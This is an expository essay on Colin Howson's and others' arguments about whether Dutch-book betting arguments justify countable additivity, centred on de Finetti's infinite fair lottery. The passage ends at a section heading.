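# Colin Howson on Dutch-book arguments for countable additivity

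## The infinite fair lottery and the betting argument against it

Countable additivity is an axiom of standard probability theory. Everyone agrees that for a finite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Countable additivity extends that rule to infinite lists. Andrei Kolmogorov adopted it as an axiom in 1933, and the usual proofs of some of the best-known results in probability, including the strong law of large numbers, need it. Its most prominent opponent, as Bingham (2010) recounts in *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity*, was Bruno de Finetti. From 1930 on, he held that probability is a person's degree of belief, and that degrees of belief need only obey the finite rule.

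Colin Howson, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, sided with de Finetti in "De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence" (2008). Opponents of this view argued that someone whose probabilities violate countable additivity can lose money for certain on an infinite set of bets, each at a price that person considers fair. Howson denied that such a loss shows the probabilities to be inconsistent. In *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), published after his death, he concluded that they are inconsistent after all, but for a reason unrelated to betting. The dispute centers on one example, a lottery with infinitely many tickets that all have the same probability of winning.

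### Beliefs as prices

The betting argument requires a way to express opinions as numbers. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Someone who would as happily buy it as sell it at 30 cents believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain. In general, a bet on a proposition A has a stake S and a betting quotient p. The buyer pays pS and gets S back if A is true, so the buyer's net payoff is S × (1 − p) if A is true and S × (0 − p) if A is false. A negative S turns the buyer into a seller. The fair betting quotient for A is the p at which a person is indifferent between the two sides of the bet, and de Finetti identified it with the person's degree of belief in A.

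Some sets of quotients can expose a person to a certain loss. Suppose a person prices two horses in the same race at 0.3 each, and prices "one of these two horses wins" at 0.5. A bookmaker sells the person a $1 bet on each horse, for 60 cents in all, and buys from the person a $1 bet on the pair for 50 cents. If either horse wins, the person collects $1 from the bookmaker and owes $1 back on the pair. If neither wins, nobody collects anything. Either way, the person loses 10 cents.

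Philosophers call such a collection of bets a Dutch book if each bet is acceptable at the person's own prices but together they lose the person money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to make one against anyone who breaks any of the elementary axioms of probability. It also reports that John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book out of finitely many bets against a person whose betting quotients obey those axioms. De Finetti called quotients that are immune to a Dutch book "coherent".

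The bettor with the two horses broke finite additivity, the rule that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. Repeated application extends the rule to three events, or to three million. Countable additivity is the same equation for an endless list of mutually exclusive events:

P(E1 or E2 or E3 or …) = P(E1) + P(E2) + P(E3) + …

The sum on the right is the limit that the running totals approach. Repeating the finite rule never yields this equation, since each application adds one more event and infinitely many always remain. So a probability function can obey finite additivity but violate countable additivity, in which case mathematicians call it merely finitely additive.

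### A ticket for every integer

De Finetti's example of such a function comes from a draw of one positive integer in which every integer has the same probability. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, explains why this conflicts with countable additivity. Suppose each integer had some positive probability, say one in a million. Two million integers would then have a combined probability of 2, which is impossible, and any smaller positive probability leads to the same problem with more integers. So if probabilities are real numbers, each integer must have probability 0. Some integer is certain to be drawn, so countable additivity requires these probabilities to add up to 1, but an infinite sum of zeros is 0.

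A ticket with probability 0 can still win this lottery, just as a point picked at random from a line had probability 0 of being picked. The fair lottery is also consistent with the finite rules of probability. Bingham notes that uniform distributions over the integers exist if only finite additivity is required. Every finite set of tickets gets probability 0, and in some versions the even numbers get 1/2, the multiples of three get 1/3, and so on for every other divisor.

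### Two sure losses

The betting argument is supposed to reveal a problem with believing that the lottery is fair. A person who believes this prices a $1 bet on each ticket at zero, and so is willing to give such bets away. If they give away one on every ticket, they collect nothing and must pay $1 to whoever holds the bet on the winning integer. They lose $1 whichever integer is drawn, and could have worked this out before the draw.

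Bartha calculates that a seller who charges p1 dollars for a bet on ticket 1, p2 for ticket 2 and so on has a net gain of (p1 + p2 + p3 + …) − 1. The seller loses money whenever the prices add up to less than 1.

A mixed lottery shows that a sure loss can arise even when every ticket has a positive price. This matters because it is odd to give away a bet that could cost a dollar, and Bartha regards 0 as too low a price for something that might pay off. The mathematician Lester Dubins put the mixed lottery to de Finetti to raise a different difficulty. A fair coin decides whether the winning number comes from the infinite fair lottery or from a coin-toss lottery, in which somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and the winning number is the number of tosses. Ticket n has probability 1/2^n in the coin-toss lottery and zero in the infinite fair lottery, so its probability in the mixture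 is 1/2^(n+1).

| Ticket | Probability in the coin-toss lottery | Probability in the fair lottery | Price of a $1 bet in the mixed lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | $0.25 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | $0.125 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | $0.0625 |
| n | 1/2 to the power n | 0 | 1/2 to the power n+1, in dollars |
| Sum over all tickets | 1 | 0 | $0.50 |

Now every ticket has a positive price. A person who sells a $1 bet on each ticket collects $0.50 in total and pays out $1, for a certain loss of $0.50. This loss corresponds to the half of the probability that the person has assigned to the fair lottery, which gives each ticket probability zero.

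Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, extends the argument beyond lotteries to any case where countable additivity fails. Take an event A that can happen in infinitely many mutually exclusive ways, A1, A2, A3 and so on. By finite additivity, the prices of any finite number of these cannot add up to more than the price of A, so if the infinite sum differs from the price of A, it must be lower. The person buys a $1 bet on A and sells a $1 bet on each of the ways, and so pays more than they receive. If A happens, they win a dollar on A but owe it to whoever holds the bet on the way it happened. If A does not happen, no further money changes hands.

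Both losses require the entire infinite set of bets. Someone who sells bets on only the first ten tickets of the mixed lottery takes in a little under 50 cents and keeps all of it if the winning number is 11 or higher. Someone who sells bets on any other finite batch likewise keeps all the money if the winning ticket is outside that batch.

The argument is several decades older than Howson's article. Lopez-Wild and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both credit Ernest Adams's *On Rational Betting Systems* (1962), and Bartha traces such arguments to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1957. Howson himself once supported this kind of argument. Bartha lists the 1993 edition of Howson and Peter Urbach's textbook *Scientific Reasoning* among the works that use a Dutch book to defend countable additivity.

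### De Finetti's case for the lottery

De Finetti knew that his lottery led to a sure loss but defended it anyway on grounds of symmetry. As far as anyone can tell, the holders of ticket 7 and ticket 7,000,000 are in the same position, so a person should at least be free to regard their tickets as equally good. Nobody objects to equal probabilities in a raffle with a thousand tickets, or to a uniform distribution over the real numbers between 0 and 1, which far outnumber the integers. Countable additivity allows both of these but rules out equal probabilities for a lottery with one ticket for each positive integer.

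The prohibition also forces a person to concentrate almost all their probability on finitely many tickets. If the probabilities of the tickets add up to 1, the running total gets as close to 1 as one likes, so there is some number N such that the person must be at least 99% sure that the winning ticket is N or lower. In the coin-toss lottery N is 7. A flatter distribution makes N larger, but such a number always exists, and the infinitely many tickets beyond it share at most 1%. De Finetti complained that the axiom compels people "to assign practically the entire probability to some finite set of events", perhaps one chosen arbitrarily. He found this strange because a formal axiom should be used to check whether opinions fit together, not to supply them. He did not object to people holding lopsided opinions, or to countable additivity where it is useful. As Howson stresses, he rejected it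 only as a rule for all cases.

Bartha reports that the philosopher Kevin Kelly extends the complaint from lotteries to scientific hypotheses, such as the claim that all ravens are black. By the reasoning just given, someone whose probabilities are countably additive must be nearly certain that the first counterexample, if there ever is one, will turn up within some finite stretch of observations, however many more could follow. It is hard to see how the mere consistency of one's opinions could settle when a counterexample would appear.

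This is a good case for permitting the lottery, but it was hard for de Finetti to make because he had defined coherence as the absence of a sure loss, and infinitely many bets on the lottery can guarantee one. Howson concedes that this definition and permitting the lottery appear to be in clear conflict. De Finetti responded by counting only finite sets of bets when testing for coherence, on the ground that an argument from infinitely many bets begs the question.

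### Williamson's defence of countable additivity

In *Countable Additivity and Subjective Probability* (1999), Jon Williamson argues from de Finetti's own definition of degrees of belief as betting quotients. He thinks the foundations of subjective probability should decide which axioms bind a person, regardless of whether we like the consequences. So it doesn't count in favor of countable additivity that mathematicians need it for their theorems, or against it that it rules out the infinite fair lottery. If degrees of belief are betting quotients, and a sure loss disqualifies them, the only remaining question is which sets of quotients lead to a sure loss, and that question is mathematical.

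Williamson answers it with a theorem, which Easwaran restates in *Why Countable Additivity?*. A person announces a quotient for each ticket, q1, q2, q3 and so on. An opponent then chooses a stake for each ticket, S1, S2, S3 and so on, positive if the person buys the bet and negative if they sell it. When ticket T wins, the person's net gain is the stake on T minus the total price, q1S1 + q2S2 + q3S3 + …. The opponent must choose stakes for which the absolute values of these prices have a finite sum, so that only a finite amount of money changes hands in the initial buying and selling.

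If the quotients add up to less than 1, the opponent sets every stake at −1, so the person sells a $1 bet on every ticket for less than the dollar they will have to pay out. If the quotients add up to more than 1, some finite set of them already does, and the opponent makes the person buy a $1 bet on each ticket in that set. The person spends more than a dollar and can win back at most one. A negative quotient is even easier to exploit, because the person will pay someone to take a bet on which the person can only lose more money.

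Conversely, if a person's quotients are never negative and add up to exactly 1, the total price is an average of the stakes, weighted by the quotients. A sure loss would require every stake to be smaller than this average, which is impossible. So at least one ticket would leave the person no worse off if it won, and there is no Dutch book.

This half of the theorem matters as much as the other, because if people who obey countable additivity were just as exposed to a sure loss as people who break it, that exposure would be no reason to obey it.

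This result depends on the condition on money. If infinitely much money flows in both directions, the net payoff is "infinity minus infinity", which has no definite value. Easwaran also cites the philosopher Vann McGee, who showed that if a person may spend infinitely much on bets at the outset, an opponent can make a Dutch book against anyone who gives positive probability to infinitely many possibilities, whether or not those probabilities are countably additive. So what a betting argument can prove about infinite sets of bets depends on the kind of convergence one demands of them, a point that Stern and Kadane (2013) develop in *Coherence of countably many bets*. Williamson's condition is natural, and the fair lottery meets it easily, since no money changes hands before the draw and only a single dollar does after it. Howson accepts the theorem under the same condition but disputes what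 it shows about the person who loses.

Easwaran raises a worry that Williamson does not, which is that no step in the proof requires the tickets to be countable. The same reasoning would make anyone who thinks all points on a line are equally likely incoherent, because that person too would give away a bet on each point and pay out a dollar. Few people want to rule out such distributions. Following a suggestion by Brian Skyrms, Easwaran proposes that the person accept only bets at strictly favourable prices.

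Williamson distinguishes two versions of de Finetti's appeal to symmetry. Strong uniformity requires a person who knows nothing about the draw to treat all tickets alike, while weak uniformity only permits it. Bartha finds Williamson's case against strong uniformity convincing. Weak uniformity is harder to dismiss, and Williamson needs the Dutch-book theorem to argue against it.

He does not rely on the common objection that no machine could draw an integer fairly. Howson and Urbach made that objection in 1993, arguing that any actual process would favour the low numbers. Williamson replies that this is a fact about physical chance and does not affect degrees of belief. An example from Bartha supports this reply. Two coins look the same, but one lands heads nine times in ten and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Someone who picks one at random knows that it is biased, yet reasonably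 believes to degree 0.5 that it will land heads.

Williamson also claims, reversing de Finetti's complaint, that countable additivity keeps probability subjective. The axiom requires a person to favour some tickets over others but leaves it to them which, whereas strong uniformity would give the same probabilities to everybody who is equally ignorant. This is a fair point against strong uniformity, but it is weaker against de Finetti, who asked only that people also be allowed to give every ticket the same probability. A person with that extra option has more freedom than Williamson allows.

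The strongest part of Williamson's case is therefore the theorem and the challenge that comes with it. Anyone who thinks a sure loss on three bets makes a set of beliefs unacceptable must explain why a sure loss on infinitely many bets does not. De Finetti had offered an explanation. He thought the infinite argument was circular because it assumes that infinitely many individually fair bets are also fair together. Williamson's article does not discuss this objection, and Howson made it the main point of his own article.

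## Howson's rebuttal: a sure loss need not be an inconsistency

Howson had once opposed the fair lottery, arguing that it leads to a sure loss and that no actual process could draw an integer fairly. Williamson's reply about physical chance answers most of the second objection, and Bartha adds an argument for people who still think beliefs should reflect what is physically possible. For every machine that favours ticket 3 over ticket 8, one can imagine an otherwise identical machine that swaps the two tickets. Someone who does not know which machine is in use may have no reason to prefer either ticket, even if they are certain the machine is biased. A critic can refuse to treat the two machines as equally likely, so Bartha does not regard the matter as settled. But the betting argument was now the more serious obstacle to the lottery, and Howson (2008) rejected it in *De Finetti, Countable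 Additivity, Consistency and Coherence*.

### Fair bets and fair collections of bets

De Finetti called the argument from infinitely many bets "circular". Howson thinks the philosophers Stephen Spielman and Brian Skyrms both misread this remark. It is easily mistaken for a practical complaint that nobody could place infinitely many bets, but that would be an odd complaint from de Finetti, who defended a lottery with infinitely many tickets.

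The bettor's total gain from the bets on the lottery is well defined, so Howson's objection is not about arithmetic. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, explains that infinite sets of bets need extra conditions to give the total gain a definite meaning. This is true of some sets, such as one Stern and Kadane describe, in which a person buys a bet on an event, sells it, buys it again and so on forever, so that the total cost is unclear.

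On Howson's reading, the objection is about the word "fair". A Dutch book argument starts with prices that a person considers fair one at a time, and ends with a loss on all the bets together. A collection of bets that is certain to lose money is not fair, but this counts against the separate prices only if fair bets always make a fair collection. The missing premise, which Howson calls assumption (A), is that a finite sum of bets is fair if and only if each bet in it is fair.

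Finite additivity follows from (A). Let A and B be mutually exclusive events with fair betting quotients p and q. Someone who buys a $1 bet on each pays p + q and gets back $1 if either event happens. A single $1 bet on "A or B", bought for p + q, has the same result. By (A), the separate bets on A and B are fair together, so p + q is the fair price for the bet on "A or B", and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

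Now extend (A) to infinite sums of bets whose total payoff is well defined. Take mutually exclusive events E1, E2, E3 and so on, with fair betting quotients p1, p2, p3 and so on. Someone who buys a $1 bet on each has a net payoff of

1 − (p1 + p2 + p3 + …) if one of the events happens, and

−(p1 + p2 + p3 + …) if none of them does.

These are also the payoffs of one $1 bet on "E1 or E2 or E3 or …" at a price of p1 + p2 + p3 + …. Extended (A) makes that price fair, which is countable additivity. So anyone who rejects countable additivity must already reject extended (A), and an argument that assumes extended (A) will not persuade them, which is the circularity de Finetti had in mind.

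In the lottery, the person would give away a bet on any one ticket, or on any finite number of them. They have no reason to give away bets on all the tickets, because whoever holds the full set is certain to receive a dollar. Howson concludes that the person's prices are consistent, although the bets are not fair when taken together. Accepting all the bets at once would be imprudent, but the probabilities would not be at fault.

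### The same premise in the finite case

If assuming extended (A) is circular, assuming (A) seems just as circular. Spielman objected along these lines, as did the philosopher Frederic Schick, who pointed out that a person need not value a set of bets at the sum of their separate prices. The bettor with the two horses could say that 30 cents is a fair price for a bet on either horse but 60 cents is too much for both.

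Howson accepts the objection and concludes that no Dutch book argument proves any axiom of probability by itself. In his posthumous paper, Howson recalls that de Finetti himself called the assumption "rigidity" and admitted that it is strictly false, because people are averse to risk. De Finetti kept it as an approximation for small sums, noting that the arguments for the finite rules need no more than three bets. Howson (2012), in *Modelling uncertain inference*, also endorses much of the philosopher Henry Kyburg's criticism of the indiscriminate use of Dutch books.

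Frank Ramsey, who developed a betting account of belief in the 1920s, suggested a way to avoid this difficulty, as did Skyrms later. They thought a Dutch book shows that the bettor values the same thing differently under different descriptions. Bets on each of the two horses amount to a bet on the pair, yet the bettor seems to value them at 60 cents under one description and 50 cents under the other.

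Howson replies that someone can value a package the same under every description without valuing it at the sum of its parts. The bettor prices each single bet at 30 cents and the pair at 50 cents. One gets 60 cents only by adding the separate prices, and (A) was supposed to justify adding them. A person might pay $1 for a left shoe, $1 for a right shoe and $50 for both, and would pay the same $50 whether the seller called them "a pair of shoes" or "a left shoe and a right shoe". Similarly, a person who believes the lottery is fair can value each bet at zero and the full set of bets at $1, however the set is described.

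The comparison with shoes shows that such values are not contradictory, but not that they are reasonable for bets. Two shoes are worth more together because people wear them together. It is harder to explain why two small bets on different horses should be worth more or less together than apart, which is why (A) is so tempting in the finite case.

### Consistency as in logic

Without Dutch books, Howson needs another reason to accept finite additivity, one that doesn't also commit him to countable additivity. He looks for it in deductive logic. De Finetti said that a sound set of probabilities has "coerenza", usually translated as "coherence". Howson prefers "consistency", because he takes it to be a property of the probabilities themselves, like the consistency of a set of statements, rather than of a person's behavior.

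If someone labels some statements true and others false, the labels are consistent if they can be extended to every statement in the language without breaking the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Labelling A true, B true and "A and B" false is therefore inconsistent. Howson defines consistency for probabilities in the same way, with the axioms of probability in place of the rules for truth. The prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 for the two horses are inconsistent because no function that obeys the axioms assigns all three. Haim Gaifman developed such definitions for formal languages in the 1960s, as did Dana Scott and Peter Krauss. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, extends them to the ordinary mathematical theory of probability.

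This view also answers a common objection to treating probability as a theory of belief, the problem of logical omniscience. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, including those too complicated for any human to recognise. No one could meet this standard of rationality. In *Logic with numbers*, Howson (2007) says that his theory is not meant to be a theory of rationality. People can have contradictory beliefs without being able to find the contradiction, and nobody considers this a defect of deductive logic.

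Howson points to two features of deductive consistency that favour finite additivity. One is compactness: in standard logic, an infinite set of statements is consistent if every finite part of it is. Probability judgments have this feature if they must obey only finite additivity, but not if they must also obey countable additivity. Suppose someone judges that ticket 1 has probability 0, that ticket 2 has probability 0 and so on, and that some ticket is certain to win. Together these judgments violate countable additivity, but any finite number of them are compatible with it, because all the probability can go to a ticket they do not mention.

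The other feature is independence from the surrounding language. Consistent statements remain consistent when the language gains new words. Regazzini notes that de Finetti proved a similar result for his finite definition of coherence, under which coherent probabilities can always be extended to a larger collection of events. Stern and Kadane show that this is no longer true if the definition allows infinitely many bets.

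In a version of their example, somebody draws a number between 0 and 1, and a person sets prices for $1 bets that it is below 1/2, below 1/3, below 1/4 and so on. Each price is ten cents above the length of the interval, so the prices are 60 cents, about 43 cents, 35 cents and so on. Nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices, even with infinitely many bets, as long as the total price does not depend on the order of the bets. Now the person must also price the slices from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/4 to 1/3 and so on. By finite additivity, the price of each slice is the difference between two of the existing prices, and all the slices together cost 50 cents. A bookmaker can sell the person a bet on "below 1/2" for 60 cents, buy a bet on every slice for 50 cents, and keep ten cents whatever the number is. The original prices have become incoherent only because the person had to price more events,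 and consistency in logic is not lost in this way.

The argument from compactness is weaker because it depends on the choice of logic. Logics that allow infinitely long statements are not compact, and "ticket 1 wins or ticket 2 wins or ticket 3 wins or …" is such a statement. Howson relied on a logic of this kind when he later changed his mind.

### Cox's theorem

The comparison with logic does not by itself determine which axioms probabilities must obey, so Howson turned to a theorem that the American physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, which makes no use of bets. Cox assumed that a number measures how strongly a person believes a statement given some information, and imposed three conditions. Logically equivalent statements get the same number. The number for "not A" depends only on the number for A. The number for "A and B" depends only on the number for A and the number for B given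 A. Cox argued that if the rules connecting these numbers are smooth enough, the numbers can be rescaled to obey the finite axioms of probability.

The main step requires "A and B and C" to get the same number whether a person combines A with B first or B with C first. A well-behaved rule with this property is ordinary multiplication on a suitable scale. The condition on "not" then lets us choose the scale so that the numbers for A and "not A" add up to 1, and finite additivity follows. Countable additivity does not follow, because the conditions cover only "not" and "and", and using them repeatedly produces only finite combinations.

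Cox's proof has a gap. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern described beliefs about a small, finite set of possibilities that meet Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. With so few statements, the argument about grouping applies to only a few numbers, so it does not force the rule to be multiplication. The mathematician Jeff Paris had already given a sound proof in 1994 by also assuming that the person's degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every value in the range. This assumption is plausible if the person can consider long series of coin tosses, but it is an extra premise, as (A) was.

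The theorem also gives only limited support to the fair lottery. It shows that Cox's conditions do not imply countable additivity. Someone who thinks that consistency requires more than these conditions can add one for infinite combinations, and the theorem gives no reason not to.

### Further grounds for the fair lottery

Howson therefore also needs cases in which it seems reasonable to violate countable additivity. In one, somebody picks a real number between 0 and 1 with all numbers equally likely, a distribution that everyone accepts, and a person then learns that the number is rational. There are only as many rational numbers as positive integers, so if the person still regards them all as equally likely, they have an infinite fair lottery. Countable additivity would instead require them to become nearly certain that the number belongs to some finite set of fractions, although they have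 learned only that it is a fraction. A defender of the axiom can correctly reply that the rational numbers had probability 0 to begin with, so the usual formula for updating gives 0/0 and leaves the new probabilities undefined, but this does not explain why the person should be forbidden to treat the rational numbers as equally likely.

Long-run frequencies provide another case. Regazzini recounts that in 1930 Maurice Fréchet argued that frequencies support countable additivity. In any finite number of draws, the relative frequencies of the tickets add up to 1, so Fréchet thought the probabilities they measure must too. De Finetti replied that this does not follow, because the limit of an infinite sum can differ from the sum of the limits. If successive draws produce tickets 1, 2, 3 and so on, the relative frequency of each ticket approaches 0, even though every draw produces a ticket. Howson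 uses the same point to defend the lottery. A person who knew these limiting frequencies and adopted them as degrees of belief would violate countable additivity.

Howson's remaining case is Kelly's point about convergence theorems. These theorems say that, with probability 1, a person's opinions will approach the truth as evidence accumulates, and some philosophers cite them to show that subjective probability can account for learning. Bartha describes Kelly's example, in which a person called Sextus receives an endless series of reports, each a 0 or a 1. Let t be the probability that Sextus gives to the hypothesis that every report will be a 1, and let r be the probability that a 0 will appear, but only after the first n reports. If the first n reports are all 1s, the new probability of the hypothesis is

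t / (t + r).

Under countable additivity, r shrinks to zero as n grows, so the probability of the hypothesis approaches 1. But suppose Sextus spreads the probability of a 0 evenly over all positions, as in the fair lottery. Then r stays at 1 − t, and the probability of the hypothesis stays at t. If Sextus began at 0.5, he would still be at 0.5 after a million 1s in a row. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the axiom, which rules out in advance the opinions that would never converge.

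Bartha objects that Sextus has no good reason to spread the probability evenly. One ticket is certain to win the lottery, whereas there may never be a 0, and "the first 0 is report 500" also implies that none of the 499 reports before it is a 0. This is a good reason not to adopt such opinions, but Bartha agrees that Sextus could adopt them. Howson needs only the weaker claim that they are consistent, and an unreasonable refusal to learn need not be inconsistent.

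### Is there a case against extended (A) apart from the lottery?

If the fair lottery were the only reason to reject extended (A), Howson's argument would be little better than the one he calls circular. Risk aversion is why (A) itself is only approximately true, but it does not give another reason to reject extended (A), because the person who takes all the bets loses one dollar, which is small enough for de Finetti's approximation.

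Howson mentions some indirect support in his posthumous paper. Leonard Savage's theory, which derives probabilities from a person's preferences, yields finite additivity but needs a separate assumption for countable additivity. The same appears to be true of arguments that people should obey the axioms because doing so makes their beliefs more accurate. So countable additivity is an additional commitment on these approaches too, though that does not make it mistaken.

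Stern and Kadane provide more direct evidence by showing that some versions of extended (A) fail even for people who obey countable additivity. In the coin-toss lottery, a package could consist of buying a bet on every odd ticket and selling one on every even ticket, with stakes set so that the bet on ticket n costs 1/n dollars. In numerical order, the total price is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 69 cents. If two odd tickets come before each even one, the total is 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, or about $1.04. A bookmaker can have the person buy the package in the expensive order and sell it back in the cheap one. The bets then cancel out, and the person has lost about 35 cents whichever ticket wins. Stern and Kadane prove that anyone who gives positive probability to infinitely many mutually exclusive events is exposed to a similar loss.

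It follows that extended (A) cannot apply to every infinite sum with a definite price and payoff. But its defenders can exclude this example with Williamson's condition on the prices. That condition makes the total the same in any order and still admits the bets on the fair lottery. Stern and Kadane prove that, with this restriction, a person whose probabilities are countably additive has an expected gain of zero on every permitted set of bets. Any counterexample to the restricted principle must therefore violate countable additivity, as the fair lottery does, so neither side can settle the dispute with an example that the other accepts. The best independent support for Howson's position is the result about extending prices to new events, which suggests that immunity to infinite Dutch books is not much like logical consistency.

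Howson came to see less difference between finite and infinite Dutch-book arguments. In his last paper, he says the infinite version is possibly little more questionable than the finite ones on which many people still rely. This is awkward for anyone who, like de Finetti, uses finite Dutch books to establish some axioms but dismisses the infinite one. It is less of a problem for Howson's 2008 argument, which did not base any axiom on a Dutch book alone.

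## Which bets, and how many at once, must a person accept?

The argument uses assumption (A) to get from the prices of single bets to a conclusion about a whole collection. Someone who wants to keep both the lottery and the betting argument can deny that single tickets have prices. Bartha did this in 2004, four years before Howson's article. Other writers have tried to specify which infinite collections of bets a person must accept, or have concluded that a person doesn't have to accept any.

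### A lottery without ticket prices

Bartha accepts that anyone who prices every ticket at zero is vulnerable to the Dutch book. But he thinks a person can reasonably have no price for a ticket. Any positive price is too high if it has to be the same for every ticket, and he considers zero too low. A person without a betting quotient for ticket 7 has no probability for it either, so countable additivity doesn't apply.

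Such a person can still think that two tickets are equally likely. Bartha represents this judgment with a bet on one proposition against another. The relative betting quotient of B to A is the number k for which the person considers the following bet fair, whatever the stake S.

| Outcome | The person's gain |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B is true | 0 |
| Only A is true | kS |
| Only B is true | −S |
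| Both are true | (k − 1)S |

When a fair die is rolled, B ("it lands on one or two") is twice as likely as A ("it lands on six"), so k is 2, and receiving $2 on a six is a fair exchange for paying $1 on a one or a two. If A and B have ordinary betting quotients p and q, and p is not zero, then k is q/p. But the bet is defined without p or q, so k can exist where they do not. For tickets 7 and 7,000,000, k is 1, which is what Bartha means by "equally likely". The person would be as happy to win $1 on the first and pay $1 on the second as to do the reverse.

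Relative quotients obey a version of finite additivity, so the quotient of "one of the first million tickets wins" relative to "ticket 7 wins" is a million. This quotient grows without limit as more tickets are included, so "some ticket wins" has no quotient relative to "ticket 7 wins", and Bartha calls these two propositions "probabilistically incommensurable". He concludes that a person's probabilities must be countably additive wherever they exist, and that de Finetti's lottery is no counterexample because its tickets have no probabilities.

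Bartha also wants to say that an even-numbered ticket wins with probability 1/2, but the philosopher John Norton put a paradox to him. If the odd tickets have probability 1/2, then every fourth ticket, starting with ticket 1, should have probability 1/4. Norton then renumbers the tickets. Tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on become 1, 3, 5 and so on; tickets 3, 7, 11 and so on become 2, 6, 10 and so on; and the even tickets become 4, 8, 12 and so on. Every ticket gets one new number, and every number is used exactly once. If the new numbers are as good as the old ones, the tickets with odd new numbers have probability 1/2. But these are the original tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on, which had probability 1/4.

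Bartha replies that renumbering can change the probabilities. He counts only two kinds of rearrangement as symmetries: shifting all the tickets by a fixed number of places, and permuting finitely many of them. Shifting by one place moves the odd tickets onto the even ones, which is why each group has probability 1/2. If every renumbering counted as a symmetry, the odd tickets would be as likely as tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on, and also as likely as tickets 3, 7, 11 and so on. Those two groups together make up the odd tickets, so the odd tickets would be twice as likely as themselves. Bartha proves that shifts and finite permutations never produce this result, using the fact that the order in which they are performed affects only finitely many tickets.

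A drawback of this answer is that the probability of an even number depends on how the tickets are arranged. Bartha compares the lottery to picking a point between 0 and 1, where squeezing the left half of the line into the first quarter does not make that quarter as likely as the half. His point is less convincing for a lottery, because points on a line have distances between them, whereas the number on a ticket may be only a label. If the tickets have no natural order, only the finite permutations are left. These make any two tickets equally likely, but they do not determine the probability of an even number.

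Bartha allows the exception only where a person has a reason to refuse to set betting prices for the separate possibilities, where swapping any two possibilities changes nothing relevant, and where the symmetries as a whole cannot lead to a contradiction. Kelly's example of Sextus fails the second condition, because the possible positions of the first 0 are not interchangeable. Scientists can therefore go on assuming countable additivity when they test hypotheses.

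Infinitely many relative bets can add up to a sure loss, even though each is fair by Bartha's definition. Suppose the person makes a relative bet between each ticket and the next, with stakes of 50 cents, 75 cents, 87.5 cents and so on, approaching a dollar. The first bet costs them 50 cents if ticket 1 wins and pays them 50 cents if ticket 2 wins. The second costs them 75 cents if ticket 2 wins and pays them 75 cents if ticket 3 wins. If ticket 1 wins, they lose 50 cents. If ticket 2 wins, they gain 50 cents and lose 75, and if ticket 3 wins, they gain 75 and lose 87.5. They lose something whichever ticket wins, although the loss can be arbitrarily small. With stakes of $1, $2, $3 and so on, they lose exactly $1 every time. So if infinite Dutch books discredit ordinary prices, they seem to discredit relative ones too.

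### A sure loss for everybody

Lopez-Wild sets out a Dutch book that McGee published in 1999 against people whose beliefs are countably additive. It requires only a fair coin and someone who believes the coin is fair. The bets depend on when the coin first lands tails.

| First tails | Probability | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | +$3 | −$4 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |
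| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −$1 | +$12 | −$12 | 0 | −$1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | −$1 | 0 | +$32 | −$32 | −$1 |
| Never | 0 | −$1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |

Each bet is worth $1 to the person on average. Bet 1 wins $3 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an average of $1.50 − $0.50. Bet 2 averages $3 − $2, and bet 3 averages $4 − $3. The series continues, with each new bet losing exactly what the previous one wins. So the person loses $1 on the whole collection however the coin lands, even though their probabilities are countably additive.

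Richard Pettigrew (2020), in a book also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, concludes that infinite Dutch books show nothing about rationality. The betting argument needs the premise that anyone open to a sure loss on infinitely many bets is irrational. Someone who thinks a coin is fair is open to such a loss and is plainly not irrational, so the general premise is false. This objection doesn't refute Williamson's argument, which allows only packages of bets whose prices have a finite total. That condition excludes McGee's bets, because the fair prices for their winning sides are $1.50, $3, $4, $5 and so on, which add up to infinity.

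Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reject infinite Dutch books more broadly, with an example that involves no probabilities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever other pieces she takes, she is better off taking one more, since a single piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. They argue that good bets, like good deals, can add up to a bad one, and that a person who faces infinitely many bets should choose among whole packages. In the lottery, that person can accept any finite number of favourable bets and refuse the full set.

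The apple example supports Howson without requiring anyone to accept the fair lottery. The parallel is imperfect, though, because Eve's punishment comes from an extra rule on top of the value of the pieces, while the lottery bettor's loss is just the sum of the separate bets. A defender of extended (A) can therefore say that the principle was always meant to cover only sums.

Arntzenius and colleagues also consider offers that arrive one after another, a case that Howson's remark about prudence does not cover. Suppose a bookmaker asks the lottery bettor for a free bet on ticket 1 at noon, on ticket 2 at 12:30, on ticket 3 at 12:45 and so on. The bettor never has to decide on all the bets at once, and each new bet looks worthless, so by one o'clock they may have given away a bet on every ticket. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute the resulting loss to the bettor's inability to commit to a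 plan, not to their beliefs. Eve is in the same position if Satan offers her the pieces one by one.

### Only favourable bets

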